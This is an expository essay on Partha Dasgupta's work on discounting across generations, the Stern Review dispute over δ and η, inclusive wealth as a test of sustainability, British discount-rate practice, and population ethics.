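# Partha Dasgupta on discounting, population ethics and catastrophic risk

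## Dasgupta's career and his measure of well-being across generations

Partha Dasgupta (born 1942) is a Cambridge economist who has written for more than fifty years about what living people owe to later generations, how many people there should be, and how economics should treat nature. Most of that work rests on a single calculation, a sum of human well-being over time. His disagreements with other economists and with philosophers are largely about what that sum should include and how much weight each part should get.

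Partha Dasgupta's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a physics degree from Delhi (1962), a mathematics degree from Cambridge (1965) and a Cambridge doctorate in economics (1968). In 1969 he published "On the Concept of Optimum Population", an early attempt at a question he still works on. He taught at the London School of Economics from 1971 to 1984 and then moved to Cambridge, where he held the Frank Ramsey chair from 1994 to 2010. Ramsey was the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who in 1928 worked out how much a nation ought to save, and Dasgupta's sum of well-being across generations derives from Ramsey's. Between 1989 and 1992 Dasgupta was also a professor of economics and philosophy at Stanford, and from 2014 to 2022 he chaired the management committee of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

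Dasgupta reached his widest audience late in his career, with a review of the economics of biodiversity. Philip Hammond, then Britain's finance minister, invited him to lead the independent review in spring 2019. According to the interim report, HM Treasury's *The Dasgupta Review* (2020), the government wanted an assessment of what biodiversity is worth to the economy and what its loss costs, and intended it for finance ministries, banks and businesses. The full 601-page Review appeared in February 2021. The Stockholm Resilience Centre welcomed it in *Economics of Biodiversity* (2021) as the first full assessment of its kind authorised by a national finance ministry, but the centre was not a neutral judge because its chair had been one of the reviewers.

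After more than 150 talks and meetings about the Review, Dasgupta (2022) described how officials had received it in *The Economics of Biodiversity*, an afterword. They readily accepted his proposal to include nature in measures of a country's wealth. They thought his plan to charge for the use of the high seas, and to pay countries for keeping their rainforests, was too grand for the times. They preferred to say nothing in public about population. He also found the public's interest in the subject "unreal" compared with that of the editors of leading economics journals. He published *On Natural Capital*, a book for general readers, in 2025, and an American edition followed in January 2026. Barker (2026), reviewing the book, judged that he had made the Review's conclusions accessible, at least to the reader he asks for, who "is prepared to work hard with me".

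### The sum

*Discounting climate change* (Dasgupta 2008) gives the clearest statement of the calculation. Dasgupta imagines a "social evaluator", who might be a voter, an official or a hired ethicist, comparing policies that impose costs on one generation and benefit another. To focus on time, he holds population constant and ignores differences between people alive at the same date. Each generation's well-being then depends only on its average consumption, C, which stands in for everything that makes a life go better or worse.

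The well-being function U(C) gives the well-being that a generation gets from consumption C. Dasgupta often calls this well-being "felicity". It rises with C, but ever more slowly, because a second meal does less good than a first. Well-being across the generations, seen from today, is then

W₀ = U(C₀) + U(C₁)/(1+δ) + U(C₂)/(1+δ)² + …

and so on without end. The time discount rate, δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which well-being itself counts for less because it comes later. With δ at zero, a given amount of well-being counts the same whenever it occurs. With δ at 2% a year, the well-being of people 35 years from now gets half the weight of ours.

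A second number, η (eta), sets how sharply U(C) bends. Dasgupta uses the standard family of functions in which the value of one extra unit of consumption, U′(C), is proportional to C^(−η). An extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. Economists therefore call η inequality aversion. It also measures risk aversion, because when U(C) bends, losing a sum hurts more than winning the same sum helps.

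Dasgupta draws on three arguments for adding up well-being in this way. Ramsey gave a utilitarian argument and set δ at zero. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone choosing without knowing which generation he would belong to. Tjalling Koopmans, also an economist, started from formal requirements on any consistent ranking of futures and found that they imply a δ above zero but don't determine its size. Dasgupta acknowledges that the sum is weak in one respect, since it doesn't represent people as living through time. It counts a woman's well-being at thirty and at sixty as if they belonged to two strangers. He thinks the sum is better suited to deciding how much to save for one's children than how to spread one's own spending over a lifetime.

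### From well-being to a discount rate

Governments usually weigh money spent now against damage avoided later, rather than comparing well-being directly. To do this they need the consumption discount rate, ρ (rho), the yearly rate at which extra consumption counts for less in the future. Dasgupta finds it by asking how much extra consumption people must receive next year to keep W₀ unchanged if people lose one small unit this year. The answer is 1 + ρ units.

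The loss this year is U′(C₀). The gain next year is 1 + ρ units, each adding U′(C₁), with the total divided by 1 + δ because it arrives a year later. The two balance when

U′(C₀) = (1+ρ) × U′(C₁)/(1+δ).

If consumption grows at rate g, then C₁ is (1+g) times C₀, and U′(C₀) is (1+g)^η times U′(C₁). Substituting gives

1 + ρ = (1+δ)(1+g)^η,

and when the rates are small, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

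ρ ≈ δ + ηg.

There are two reasons to discount. One is impatience, δ. The other is that later people may be richer, in which case an extra unit of consumption does them less good, and ηg measures how much less. With δ at zero, η at 2 and growth of 2% a year, ρ is 4%, and it falls to zero if growth does.

The second reason can also make ρ negative. If δ is still zero and η is still 2, but consumption falls by 1% a year, ρ is −2%. Later people are poorer, so an extra unit of consumption does them more good and the evaluator should give it more weight. By the exact formula, a unit fifty years away is worth about 2.7 units today. American friends told Dasgupta that examples with shrinking economies were unrealistic. He answered that the economies of several countries in sub-Saharan Africa shrank between 1970 and 2000, and wondered what discount rate their governments ought to have used in 1970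 had they foreseen this.

Falling consumption also makes it easier to distinguish δ from η. In a growing economy, raising either one raises ρ and shifts consumption towards the present, which is the poorer period, so a high δ can be mistaken for a concern with equality. In a shrinking economy, the future is the poorer period. Raising η then shifts consumption towards the future, while raising δ still shifts it towards the present and widens the gap. Dasgupta's broader point is that nobody can pick ρ directly. It has to be derived from an ethical view (δ and η) and a growth forecast (g), and people who disagree about ρ may disagree about either.

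### δ as the chance of extinction

In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari showed that the same sum can be derived from the risk of extinction instead of impatience. Suppose that each year humanity faces a small, constant chance δ of dying out, whatever anyone does. The probability that people still exist in year t is then about 1/(1+δ)^t. An evaluator who cares equally about every generation will multiply each generation's well-being by the probability that it exists. The result is again W₀, so discounting at rate δ need not involve favouring the present.

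Reading δ as a yearly risk of extinction makes it a claim about the world that people can check against their own beliefs. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics adopted 0.1% a year on this ground in 2006, which gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving the next century. At 2% a year, a common value in economics, the chance is about one in seven, and humanity has even odds of dying out within 35 years. Few people who use 2% can believe the risk is that high. Dasgupta accepts extinction risk as a legitimate reason for a positive δ, and says that without uncertainty he would not know how to justify one much above zero.

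### Wealth as the test of sustainability

In a Munich lecture, *Time and the Generations* (2011), Dasgupta uses the same sum, W, to judge both policies and the course an economy is on. He judges a policy by comparing W with and without it, and judges whether development is sustainable by comparing W now with W later. Sustainability is a modest standard that requires only that later people have at least the means we have, and an economy can meet it while being wasteful or unjust.

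Statisticians cannot observe W, since it runs into the indefinite future, but they can hope to count the stocks of capital from which future consumption will come. Dasgupta sorts these into produced capital (roads, buildings, machines), human capital (health, education, skills) and natural capital (ecosystems, minerals, fossil fuels). Each has an accounting price, or shadow price, which is the amount by which W would rise if society had one more unit of it. The accounting price of a hectare of mangrove, for example, is the change in W once an extra hectare's effects on consumption in every later year are counted. An accounting price can be far from the market price, and for harmful things it is negative. Dasgupta's example is a ton of carbon emitted into the atmosphere, at minus 200 dollars. Inclusive wealth is the total value of all the stocks at their accounting prices.

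Why should well-being across the generations rise when inclusive wealth rises? Given a forecast of how a society will use what it has, W depends on the stocks it starts with. Let the stocks K₁, K₂ and so on change a little over a year, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be their accounting prices. Then

change in W ≈ p₁ × (change in K₁) + p₂ × (change in K₂) + …

The right-hand side is the change in inclusive wealth at fixed prices, so the two must move in the same direction. This follows almost directly from the prices, because calculating them requires working out the effect of every asset on every later generation. The result holds even for a badly run economy, since the forecast need not be of the best possible future, but the list of stocks must include every important one. Dasgupta and the Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler published a proof in 2000. They published further proofs with Kenneth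 Arrow in 2003, along with a companion result for policy, that a project's net present value equals what it adds to inclusive wealth.

A handier test uses yearly flows. Inclusive wealth grows if consumption is less than net domestic product, which is GDP minus the depreciation of all capital, including natural capital. In an invented example, a country's GDP rises from 100 to 103. It consumes 83 and invests 20, with 12 going into machines and roads and 8 into schools and clinics. Machines and roads depreciate by 7 and schools and clinics by 3, so each kind of capital gains 5. But logging and fishing, whose sales helped GDP grow, reduce the value of forests and fish stocks by 14 at accounting prices. Net domestic product is therefore 103 − (7 + 3 + 14) = 79. The country consumes 4 more than that, so its wealth falls by 4 even though its GDP grows by 3%.

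Real cases are messier. The Munich lecture included these estimates for 1970–2000, in average annual percentage changes:

| | GDP per head | Wealth per head | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | +3.0 | −0.4 | +2.0 |
| Pakistan | +2.2 | −1.4 | +2.7 |
| Bangladesh | +1.9 | −0.8 | +2.2 |
| Nepal | +1.9 | −0.4 | +2.2 |
| China | +7.8 | +4.8 | +1.4 |
| Africa | −0.1 | −2.8 | +2.7 |

The Human Development Index, the UN's composite of income, education and life expectancy, rose in all of them. Unlike the invented country, which was running down its assets overall, the four South Asian countries had positive net investment across all kinds of capital, at 7% of GDP or more. But their populations grew faster than their wealth.

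HM Treasury's *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), a summary of the Review's headline messages, reports that between 1992 and 2014 produced capital per head doubled worldwide and human capital per head rose by about 13%, while natural capital per head fell by nearly 40%. (Dasgupta's afterword puts the rise in human capital at about 15%, using the same underlying study.) These percentages alone do not show whether total wealth per head rose or fell, because that also depends on how much of each kind of capital there was at the start, valued at accounting prices. The study's totals show inclusive wealth per head falling in more than 40 countries. Dasgupta thinks the true record is almost certainly worse, because the data leave out much of what ecosystems do to maintain soil, water and air.

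### Is nature an asset?

Spash and Hache (2021), in *The Dasgupta Review deconstructed*, reject the whole procedure. Some of their criticisms are inaccurate. They describe the Review as a way to price nature so that financiers can profit from trading it. But in his launch speech, *The Economics of Biodiversity*, Dasgupta (2021) declined to offer a social price for biomass or to recommend markets in biomass offsets, arguing that a unit of rainforest and a unit of grassland serve different functions.

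They also revive a dispute from the 1950s. Valuing capital by its future returns requires an interest rate, but the interest rate is the return on capital, which can't be known until the capital has been valued. Dasgupta's accounting prices largely avoid this circularity, because his discount rate comes from δ, η and a forecast of consumption. The published estimates are more open to the objection. Spash and Hache point out that the study behind the Review's figures counted natural capital as minerals, fossil fuels, farmland, timber and fisheries, mostly at market prices, and left out biodiversity.

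Their deepest objection would hold even with perfect data. Adding machines, schooling and wetlands together requires a common unit, and some people deny that one exists. They believe that a species has a right to exist, or that a river is sacred, and they refuse to put a price on it, much as most of us would refuse to price time with a dying parent. If enough of nature cannot be priced, nobody can compute inclusive wealth, even in principle.

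Dasgupta agrees that nature may have intrinsic value, and the Review discusses both sacredness and moral standing. In the afterword, answering a different critic, he explains that he deliberately asked readers to set intrinsic value aside. He wanted to show that people are doing themselves great harm by degrading nature even if it matters only for its usefulness, so that nobody had to settle the philosophical question first. A forest worth saving for its uses would be even more worth saving if it were also sacred. He adds that accounting prices can reflect ethical values, since laws that protect endangered species in effect set an unbounded price on them.

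This reply defends the Review's main finding well, since usefulness and intrinsic worth are both reasons not to deplete nature. It helps less when the two conflict. If the accounting value of a forest, based on its uses, is lower than that of the schools that clearing it would pay for, then felling it raises inclusive wealth. A person who holds the forest sacred will still object. Giving the forest an infinite price would prevent the felling, but it would also make the country's wealth infinite for as long as the forest stood, and therefore useless for ranking anything else. In practice, the evaluator would have to leave the forest out of the sum and treat protecting it as a constraint on the available choices.

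## How much to save for the future: discounting and the Stern Review

In October 2006 Nicholas Stern, an economist whom the British Treasury had asked to study climate change, concluded that the world should spend about 1% of its income each year on cutting emissions. Many economists thought he had discounted the future too little. Dasgupta accepted Stern's time discount rate, δ, of 0.1% a year, but disagreed with his inequality aversion, η, of 1. People often list Dasgupta among the economists who thought Stern discounted too little, and *Stern and his critics on discounting and climate change* (Quiggin, 2007) names him alongside William Nordhaus of Yale as a critic who found Stern's discounting parameters extremely low. That description fits only his view of η.

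In *Accounting for well-being*, a short response to the Stern Review, Dasgupta wrote that he had "little problem" with 0.1% but found the value of η "deeply unsatisfactory". He argued that setting η at 1 implies that people alive now should make huge sacrifices for descendants who will probably be much richer. He also thought readers would attribute the Review's call for urgent action to new climate science, when it came mostly from the two ethical parameters. The economist William Cline had chosen similar values in a 1992 book and also called for aggressive cuts, based on the climate science of the time.

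The table shows the values Dasgupta compared in 2008 and the consumption discount rate, ρ, that each pair implies if consumption grows at 1.3% a year, Stern's central forecast. (Dasgupta's paper misprints Cline's rate as 2.05%.) The last column gives today's value of a $1,000 loss a century from now.

| | δ | η | ρ | Value today of $1,000 lost in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 1.95% | $145 |
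| Nordhaus | 3% | 1 | 4.3% | $15 |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.4% | $249 |

The same loss counts for about 17 times less at Nordhaus's rate than at Stern's. This gap also affects the price of carbon, which is the damage that one more ton emitted today does to everyone, now and later. Nordhaus put it at about $13 and Stern at about $310. When Nordhaus's climate model was run with Stern's δ, the price rose to about $150, and with a somewhat grimmer worst case it reached $400. So δ alone accounts for most of the disagreement. The exercise didn't test the effect of η, because both men had set it at 1.

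Dasgupta accepted Stern's δ of 0.1%, the number that contributed most to Stern's conclusion. If one keeps that δ and raises η to 3, which Dasgupta thought reasonable, ρ comes to 4.0% on Stern's growth forecast and the $1,000 loss is worth about $20 today, which is nearly Nordhaus's answer. But Dasgupta did not conclude that the world should spend less on the climate. Because η also measures aversion to risk, a higher value gives more weight to the chance that warming will leave later people poor. It could justify spending more or less than 1% of income, depending on whether that danger outweighs expected growth. He complained that Stern had not run his model with other values of η to find out.

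### The saving test

Few people have an intuition about what η should be. Dasgupta puts a value into a simple model of an economy, works out how much people there ought to save, and judges whether that amount is tolerable.

In his economy, wealth includes every kind of capital and earns a constant return r. There is no other source of growth. Suppose the evaluator has found the best possible plan. Then ρ must equal r. If ρ were lower, a unit saved today would grow into more than the evaluator needs as compensation for giving it up, so society should save more. If ρ were higher, it should save less. Since ρ ≈ δ + ηg, consumption on the best plan grows at

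g ≈ (r − δ)/η.

Growth has to come from saving. Wealth K produces rK a year, so if society saves a share s of its output, wealth grows by s × rK, which is a rate of sr. Consumption grows at the same rate, so sr = g and therefore

s ≈ (r − δ)/(ηr).

With a 4% return and Stern's δ of 0.1%, the results are:

| η | Share of output saved | Growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 49% | 2.0% |
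| 3 | 32% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 24% | 1.0% |

Dasgupta called the 97% saving rate "patently absurd". A society producing 100 units a year could consume all 100 for ever if it saved nothing. Under the plan for η = 1, it would start by consuming about 2.5 and take roughly 95 years to get back to 100. Everyone alive at the start would live and die in poverty for the sake of people far richer than themselves. He also saw a warning sign in the fact that, when η is 1, the share of its wealth that society should carry forward each year depends only on δ. The evaluator would therefore give the same advice whether capital was very productive or barely productive.

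Dasgupta concluded that η should lie between 2 and 3, and perhaps higher. But Nordhaus's values, a δ of 3% and an η of 1, also pass the test, because they give a saving rate of 25%, about the same as Stern's δ with an η of 4. The test therefore implies that either δ or η must be high enough to restrain saving, but not which one. Dasgupta chose η on moral grounds. A high η lets the present generation save less because it is poorer than later generations, not merely because it comes first, as a high δ would.

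### Is the test fair?

Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, replied on his blog in November 2006 that Dasgupta was wrong to leave out technical progress. In Quiggin's account of the objection, if the return on saving is 4%, an economy that grows only by saving has to save 25% of its income to grow by 1% a year. China was then saving 40% and growing at about 8%, but its growth would have been 1.6% in Dasgupta's model. Better technology explains much of the difference. If it will make later generations richer anyway, the present one has less reason to save. In the textbook growth model with technical progress, the best long-run saving rate never exceeds capital's share of national income, roughly a third, even when δ is zero.

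Dasgupta answered that his "wealth" already includes skills, knowledge and nature as well as machines, so all growth in labour productivity in his model comes from investment. Adding technical progress that requires no investment would let consumption grow faster than any constant rate, which no economy has managed for long.

This reply is consistent, but it weakens a comparison Dasgupta had made in 2006 between the 97% and Britain's saving rate of about 15% of GDP. The official figure leaves out most spending on education and other investment in people, so by his measure Britain was saving more than 15%. A country can also adopt some useful techniques at little cost after others have paid to develop them. DeLong's objection therefore shows that the 97% is a poor forecast of what Stern's ethics would require of a real country. It does less to defend η = 1 as a principle, because Dasgupta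 wants values that give tolerable advice in any economy we can imagine, including one where growth has to be paid for.

Quiggin also objected that if investors could find unlimited riskless projects paying 4%, government bonds would pay 4% too, but in practice they paid 1 to 2% after inflation. A lower return hardly changes Dasgupta's result, though. At 2%, the formula still implies saving 95% of output when η is 1. A return that falls as people save more would change the result, because the case for further sacrifice would weaken as wealth built up. Dasgupta assumed a constant return partly to solve the model exactly.

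Stern protested in 2008 that the 97% came from a very artificial model. Dasgupta agreed that it did, but he thought large climate models were worse for the purpose because nobody can tell which assumption is producing which result. I think a simple model is enough to expose a bad consequence of an ethical rule, but judging how much that consequence matters for climate policy takes a realistic one.

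### Rich and poor

Dasgupta also tested values of η by comparing two people alive today, one living on $360 a year and the other on $36,000. With η at 1, a 1% loss to either is equally bad. With η at 2, a 1% loss to the poor person, $3.60, is as bad as a 50% loss to the rich one. With η at 3, it is as bad as a 93% loss, which would leave the rich person with $2,520.

He admitted that perhaps not many people would accept even the 50% trade, which, taken at face value, counts against the values he recommends. He set the test aside because our reactions to such transfers also reflect worries about incentives, such as the worry that heavy taxes discourage work, and the example ignores these. He thought that asking what a generation should leave to its descendants avoids some of those worries.

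Quiggin defends η = 1 using less extreme incomes. Average world income was about $7,000 a head when he wrote, and Stern's projections put it near $100,000 in 2100. With η at 1 and no time discounting, giving up $70 now is worthwhile only if it brings people in 2100 at least $1,000, so η = 1 already takes into account that they will be richer. With η at 2, they would have to gain about $14,000. The same numbers apply to redistribution today. With η at 1, taking $1,000 from a household on $100,000 is justified if at least $70 reaches people on $7,000, and with η at 2 it is justified if $5 does.

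Evidence from behaviour does not settle the choice of η. Quiggin cites estimates of around 0.5 from how workers respond to risk, while returns on shares seem to imply a value above 1. He regards Stern's figure as a reasonable compromise. Dasgupta cites Robert Hall's 1988 study of American consumers, which put η at roughly 2 to 4. He also points out that Stern, in a 1976 paper, inferred a value of 2 from British income tax rates.

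A high η strengthens the case for foreign aid. Average consumption in rich countries was about 20 times that in poor ones, so with η at 3 an extra dollar does about 8,000 times as much good in a poor country as in a rich one. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that rich countries give little aid, and doubted their professed concern for the people climate change will hurt. He suggested building up poor economies first and dealing with the climate later, when people are richer.

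Dasgupta replied that rich countries are responsible for much of the warming, so they owe something to the people it will harm, most of whom will live in the tropics. Today's poverty, he argued, has many causes, including bad government, that outsiders can't easily put right. He conceded that the argument was not airtight. It explains why the rich might have a special duty to future victims of warming, but that duty comes from having caused harm, and η measures only how much an extra dollar is worth to people at different incomes.

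He also doubted that one constant could serve all these purposes. Economists keep η the same at every level of consumption because it makes the mathematics easier, and he suggested trying well-being functions in which η rises as people get richer.

### Rawls and the limit of equality

If raising η protects the present generation, one might keep raising it. With η at 20, an extra unit of consumption counts about a million times more for one person than for someone twice as rich. As η grows without limit, the evaluator comes to care only about whoever is worst off. This is maximin, the rule of making the worst-off position as good as possible, associated with the American philosopher John Rawls.

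If aversion to inequality (η) is infinite, the saving rate in Dasgupta's formula, (r − δ)/(ηr), is zero. Any saving would make the first generation poorer than its successors, and no gain to later generations could make up for that loss. A society that starts poor therefore stays poor forever, even if a small sacrifice now would free all its descendants from poverty.

Rawls saw the difficulty and did not apply maximin to saving in this simple form. He proposed a "just savings principle" that people would agree on if they did not know which generation they belonged to but knew they would care about their children. In two 1974 papers, Dasgupta examined the effects of applying maximin to well-being when each generation's well-being depends on its own consumption and its children's. Maximin then allows saving, but later generations may have no reason to carry out the savings plan.

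An invented example shows why. Whatever a generation leaves unconsumed doubles before its children inherit it, and each generation scores its own life by multiplying its consumption by its children's. The parents start with 100. If every generation consumes 50, wealth stays at 100 and everyone scores 2,500. Under the maximin plan, the parents consume 37.5, the children 75 and the grandchildren 37.5, alternating for ever, and everyone scores about 2,813.

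The plan fails when the children's turn comes. They inherit 125, and the plan requires them to consume 75 and run wealth back down to 100. But if they apply maximin afresh, they will consume only about 47 and save the rest. The parents, who sacrificed so that their children could consume 75, end up with a score of about 1,758, which is worse than they would have done with equal consumption.

Dasgupta therefore looked for saving rules that each generation would willingly follow if it expected later generations to do the same. In the example, one such rule is to consume half of what you inherit. Everyone then consumes 50, and no generation can gain by departing from the rule on its own. Yet every generation would score higher on the alternating plan if it could rely on the others to follow it. He found more generally that, even when generations are willing to keep to a saving rule, there can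 be changes to it that would benefit them all.

### Markets, philosophers and citizens

Nordhaus avoided moral argument about δ and η by inferring them from what people do. He set η at 1 for convenience, subtracted growth from the return investors earn on capital, and treated the remainder as δ. Dasgupta thought this "an interesting, democratic move" because it draws on the choices people make about saving, schooling and voting. When the philosopher John Broome objected that democracy requires debate as well as market data, Dasgupta replied that taxpayers do debate and read newspapers.

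He still rejected the method, for three reasons. First, private returns are a poor guide to what society gains. Emissions harm people who have no part in the transaction, so an investment in fossil fuels can earn its owner a profit while making society poorer. Second, market data give only one equation for two unknowns, δ and η. With a return of 4% and growth of 1.3%, an η of 1 implies a δ of 2.7%, but an η of 3 implies a δ of 0.1%, and both pairs fit the data equally well. Third, he doubted that even thoughtful households choose by maximising a sum like W₀.

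Quiggin adds that the answer depends on which market's returns are used. American shares had historically returned about 7% a year after inflation and government bonds about 1%. With bond rates of 1 to 2%, growth at about the same rate and η at 1, δ is close to zero, so the method that gave Nordhaus 3% can also support Stern.

Dasgupta was harsher about Stern and Cline than about Nordhaus, who had at least been consistent. Stern and Cline took η from studies of consumers but δ from moral philosophers, which Dasgupta called "neither good economics nor good philosophy". The criticism has force because estimates of the two parameters depend on each other. An economist who infers an η of 1 from saving behaviour by assuming people are impatient can't then set δ to zero and still claim that the data support that η. Someone could defend the mixture by saying that η is a factual matter of how much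 people benefit from money, while δ concerns fairness to other people, but they would need evidence about η that doesn't come from saving.

Nordhaus and Schelling also had a practical worry that if governments discount climate projects at a low rate, those projects may crowd out investments that earn more and would leave future generations richer. Dasgupta responded by adjusting a project's cost instead of its discount rate. Suppose capital earns 4%, society saves only 20% of output, δ is 0.1% and η is 2. Growth is then 0.8% and ρ is 1.7%. A pound of investment produces 3.2 pence of extra consumption in its first year, rising by 0.8% a year. Discounted at 1.7%, that stream is worth about £3.50. The cost of a climate project should therefore include £3.50 for each pound of investment it displaces and £1 for each pound of consumption.

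Dasgupta found the philosophers' case for a δ near zero hard to rebut, but he did not want to impose it. He wrote his 2008 paper for an imaginary citizen deciding what to ask of her political leaders. He saw a fine line between ethical thinking and "authoritarian impulses", and thought that if she remained unpersuaded, her view should count as much as his. He therefore wanted economists to show her how the results change with δ as well as η.

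### British practice in 2026

British officials use the same formula to appraise public projects, following the Treasury's manual, the Green Book. Until 2026 they set δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, and added 1% for catastrophic risk, which made 3.5%. In December 2025 the Treasury appointed two economists to review the rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended keeping δ at 0.5%, raising η to 1.25 and lowering growth to 1.5%. They then took off 0.5% because the possibility of rare economic disasters gives society a reason to save more. The total is

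0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

They rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' practice, and added 1% because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with the economy. The resulting rate is 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. Beyond that, they want officials to analyse well-being directly. Freeman and Groom (2026) also judged that the old 1% for catastrophic risk overstated the danger of society collapsing altogether.

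The government adopted the 3% headline rate in its autumn Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

The recommended η moves toward Dasgupta's range of 2 to 3 but stays well below it, and the recommended δ is five times Stern's. In Dasgupta's model economy with a 4% return, these values would imply saving 70% of output. That would probably not trouble Freeman and Groom, who regard the formula as a practical simplification and check its result against markets. Dasgupta thought markets were a poor guide for problems like climate change.

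Freeman and Groom also differ from Dasgupta on how to handle disagreement. Officials appraising very long projects have repeated the calculation with δ set to zero. Freeman and Groom want to end this practice because they think a present value should reflect the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect later generations, they would have officials publish the undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that people could discuss fairness separately. Dasgupta's citizen could then see who gains and who bears the costs, but she would have to work out for herself whether the project passes with her own δ.

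## How many people there should be: population ethics and the limits of nature

Participants in the dispute over discounting took the size of each generation as given. Dasgupta had dropped that assumption in his 1969 paper and returned to the subject over the next five decades, most fully in the essay *Birth and Death* (2016) and the book built around it, *Time and the Generations* (2019). When people can choose how many children to have, they can raise total well-being by improving lives or by adding them, and an evaluator has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

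### Total utilitarianism and its zero

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, counting everyone who ever lives. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who gave the view its classic statement, saw that it favours a larger population as long as the newcomers' happiness exceeds what everyone else loses by making room for them. A life adds to the sum only if its well-being is above zero, so the calculation depends on what zero means. In Dasgupta's usage, zero separates lives that are good for the person living them from lives that are not. The consumption that puts a life exactly at zero is denoted c₀.

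An invented economy, simpler than Dasgupta's own models, shows what the view recommends. It produces a fixed output Y, which n people share equally, so each consumes c = Y/n. Let well-being be U = 1 − c₀/c, which is zero at c₀ and approaches 1 as people get very rich. The sum is then

n × U = n − c₀n²/Y,

and it peaks at n = Y/(2c₀), where everyone consumes 2c₀. If output would keep 10 billion people at c₀, the best population is 5 billion at twice that level. An invention that doubled output would double the population and leave everyone on 2c₀.

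That function has an inequality aversion, η, of 2. For other values of η above 1, if U = 1 − (c₀/c)^(η−1), the best level of consumption is c₀ × η^(1/(η−1)). This is 1.73c₀ when η is 3 and 1.29c₀ when η is 10, and it never exceeds 2.72c₀. The higher η is, the less anyone gains from consuming much more than c₀, so the evaluator does better by spreading the output over more people. Dasgupta had found this in 1969.

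In 1984 the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave a version of this result the name still used today, the Repugnant Conclusion. His conclusion is that, for any large population with excellent lives, total utilitarianism would prefer some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. In the invented economy, by contrast, people can have high well-being even when their living standard is close to the zero line. Well-being at the optimum is 1 − 1/η, so with η at 10, people consume only 29% more than c₀ but enjoy 90% of the highest well-being anyone could have. Parfit's conclusion also doesn't need a fixed output, since he can imagine a population as large as he likes.

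Dasgupta doesn't think the conclusion refutes the theory. He argues that once people have settled where zero lies, they should accept that any life above it is good for the person who lives it. In *Birth and Death* he suggests that Sidgwick misinterpreted the zero, which may be why philosophers found it repugnant that the theory so strongly favors births. On this view, someone who pictures a life just above zero as wretched has put the zero too low.

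### The parents' point of view

Dasgupta nevertheless rejects total utilitarianism as a guide to how many people there should be. The people who decide how many children to have already exist and will share what they have with those children, whereas Sidgwick judged from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". In *Lives and well-being*, Dasgupta (1988) argued that non-existence is not a state a person can be in, so choices between different numbers of people are unlike choices between better and worse lives for the same people. He also did not think a social contract could settle the question. In *Population, consumption and resources*, Dasgupta (1997) pointed out that potential people, unlike future people, cannot be parties to any contract.

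In an example from the book based on *Sleeping Beauty*, Dasgupta compares parents deciding whether to have a daughter with parents deciding whether to revive a daughter who lies unconscious (recounted in Harcourt 2020, *Unravelling the 'P' Word in Environment and Development*). Suppose the parents' sacrifice and the girl's future well-being are the same in both cases. Adding up well-being then gives the same result for both, but most people think the parents owe far more to the daughter who already exists.

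From this Dasgupta derives generation-relative utilitarianism. People now alive count their own well-being, and one another's, at full weight. They count a potential person's well-being at a lower weight, μ (mu), between 0 and 1. He adapts the idea from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that morality permits each of us to give our own interests somewhat more weight than other people's. With N₀ people alive and N₁ more under consideration, the living choose N₁ to maximise

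(N₀ + μN₁) × U(Y/(N₀ + N₁)).

The discount applies only to the decision to create someone. Once born, children have the same claim on output as their parents, and the parents know this when they choose. Suppose 1 billion people already live in the invented economy, where output would keep 10 billion at c₀:

| Weight on potential people | Best total population | Consumption each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 billion | 2c₀ |
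| 0.5 | 4.5 billion | 2.2c₀ |
| 0.25 | 3.5 billion | 2.9c₀ |
| 0.11 | 1 billion (no children) | 10c₀ |

Any weight above zero still makes the prospect of a good life a reason to create someone. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, starts from the common intuition that adding a happy person is morally neutral, so a couple who could have a happy child without making anyone else worse off do nothing wrong by declining. Dasgupta doesn't share this intuition and thinks the couple have a reason to have the child.

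The economist Eric Maskin, one of the book's commentators, noticed that Dasgupta gives the prerogative to the whole living generation, whereas Scheffler gave it to individuals. In *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, he sets out the alternative, in which one person gives herself full weight and everyone else, living or potential, a weight of μ. Her own weight is negligible among billions of people, and everyone else is weighted equally, so the population she judges best is almost exactly the total utilitarian one. In the invented economy, that population is again 5 billion.

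Maskin did not recommend the switch, and Dasgupta has a reason to resist it. His *Sleeping Beauty* argument concerns what people owe to those who exist, including strangers, and has little to do with self-interest. The case for a smaller population therefore depends on existence making a moral difference, and a general permission to favour oneself would not support it.

### Do the rankings go round in a circle?

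Critics have called the theory incoherent because its rankings can be circular. In another invented case, a couple have three options and give a potential child a weight of 0.25.

| | Each parent's well-being | Child's well-being | Couple's score before birth | Family's score after birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No child | 20 | – | 40 | – |
| Child, parents keep more | 19 | 12 | 41 | 50 |
| Child, equal shares | 17 | 17 | 38.25 | 51 |

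Before the birth, the couple would rather have a child and keep more than an equal share than have no child, but they would rather have no child than have one and share equally. Once the child is born, the three of them prefer equal shares to the couple keeping more, so for each option, another is preferred either before or after the birth.

Dasgupta replies that the circle combines the judgements of different groups. Two people make the first two comparisons and three people make the last. In an Oxford lecture, also called *Birth and Death*, he called the intransitivity illusory for this reason, and in the essay he argued that the charge would succeed only if someone had to rank the outcomes from no one's standpoint in particular. In Broome's account of the decision procedure Dasgupta recommends, the couple first work out what each possible population would choose for itself, weighing its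 members equally. A family with a child would choose equal shares. The couple then use their own weights to compare that outcome with having no child, and choose to have none (40 against 38.25). They can't plan to keep more for themselves, because they know they would no longer think it right once the child was there.

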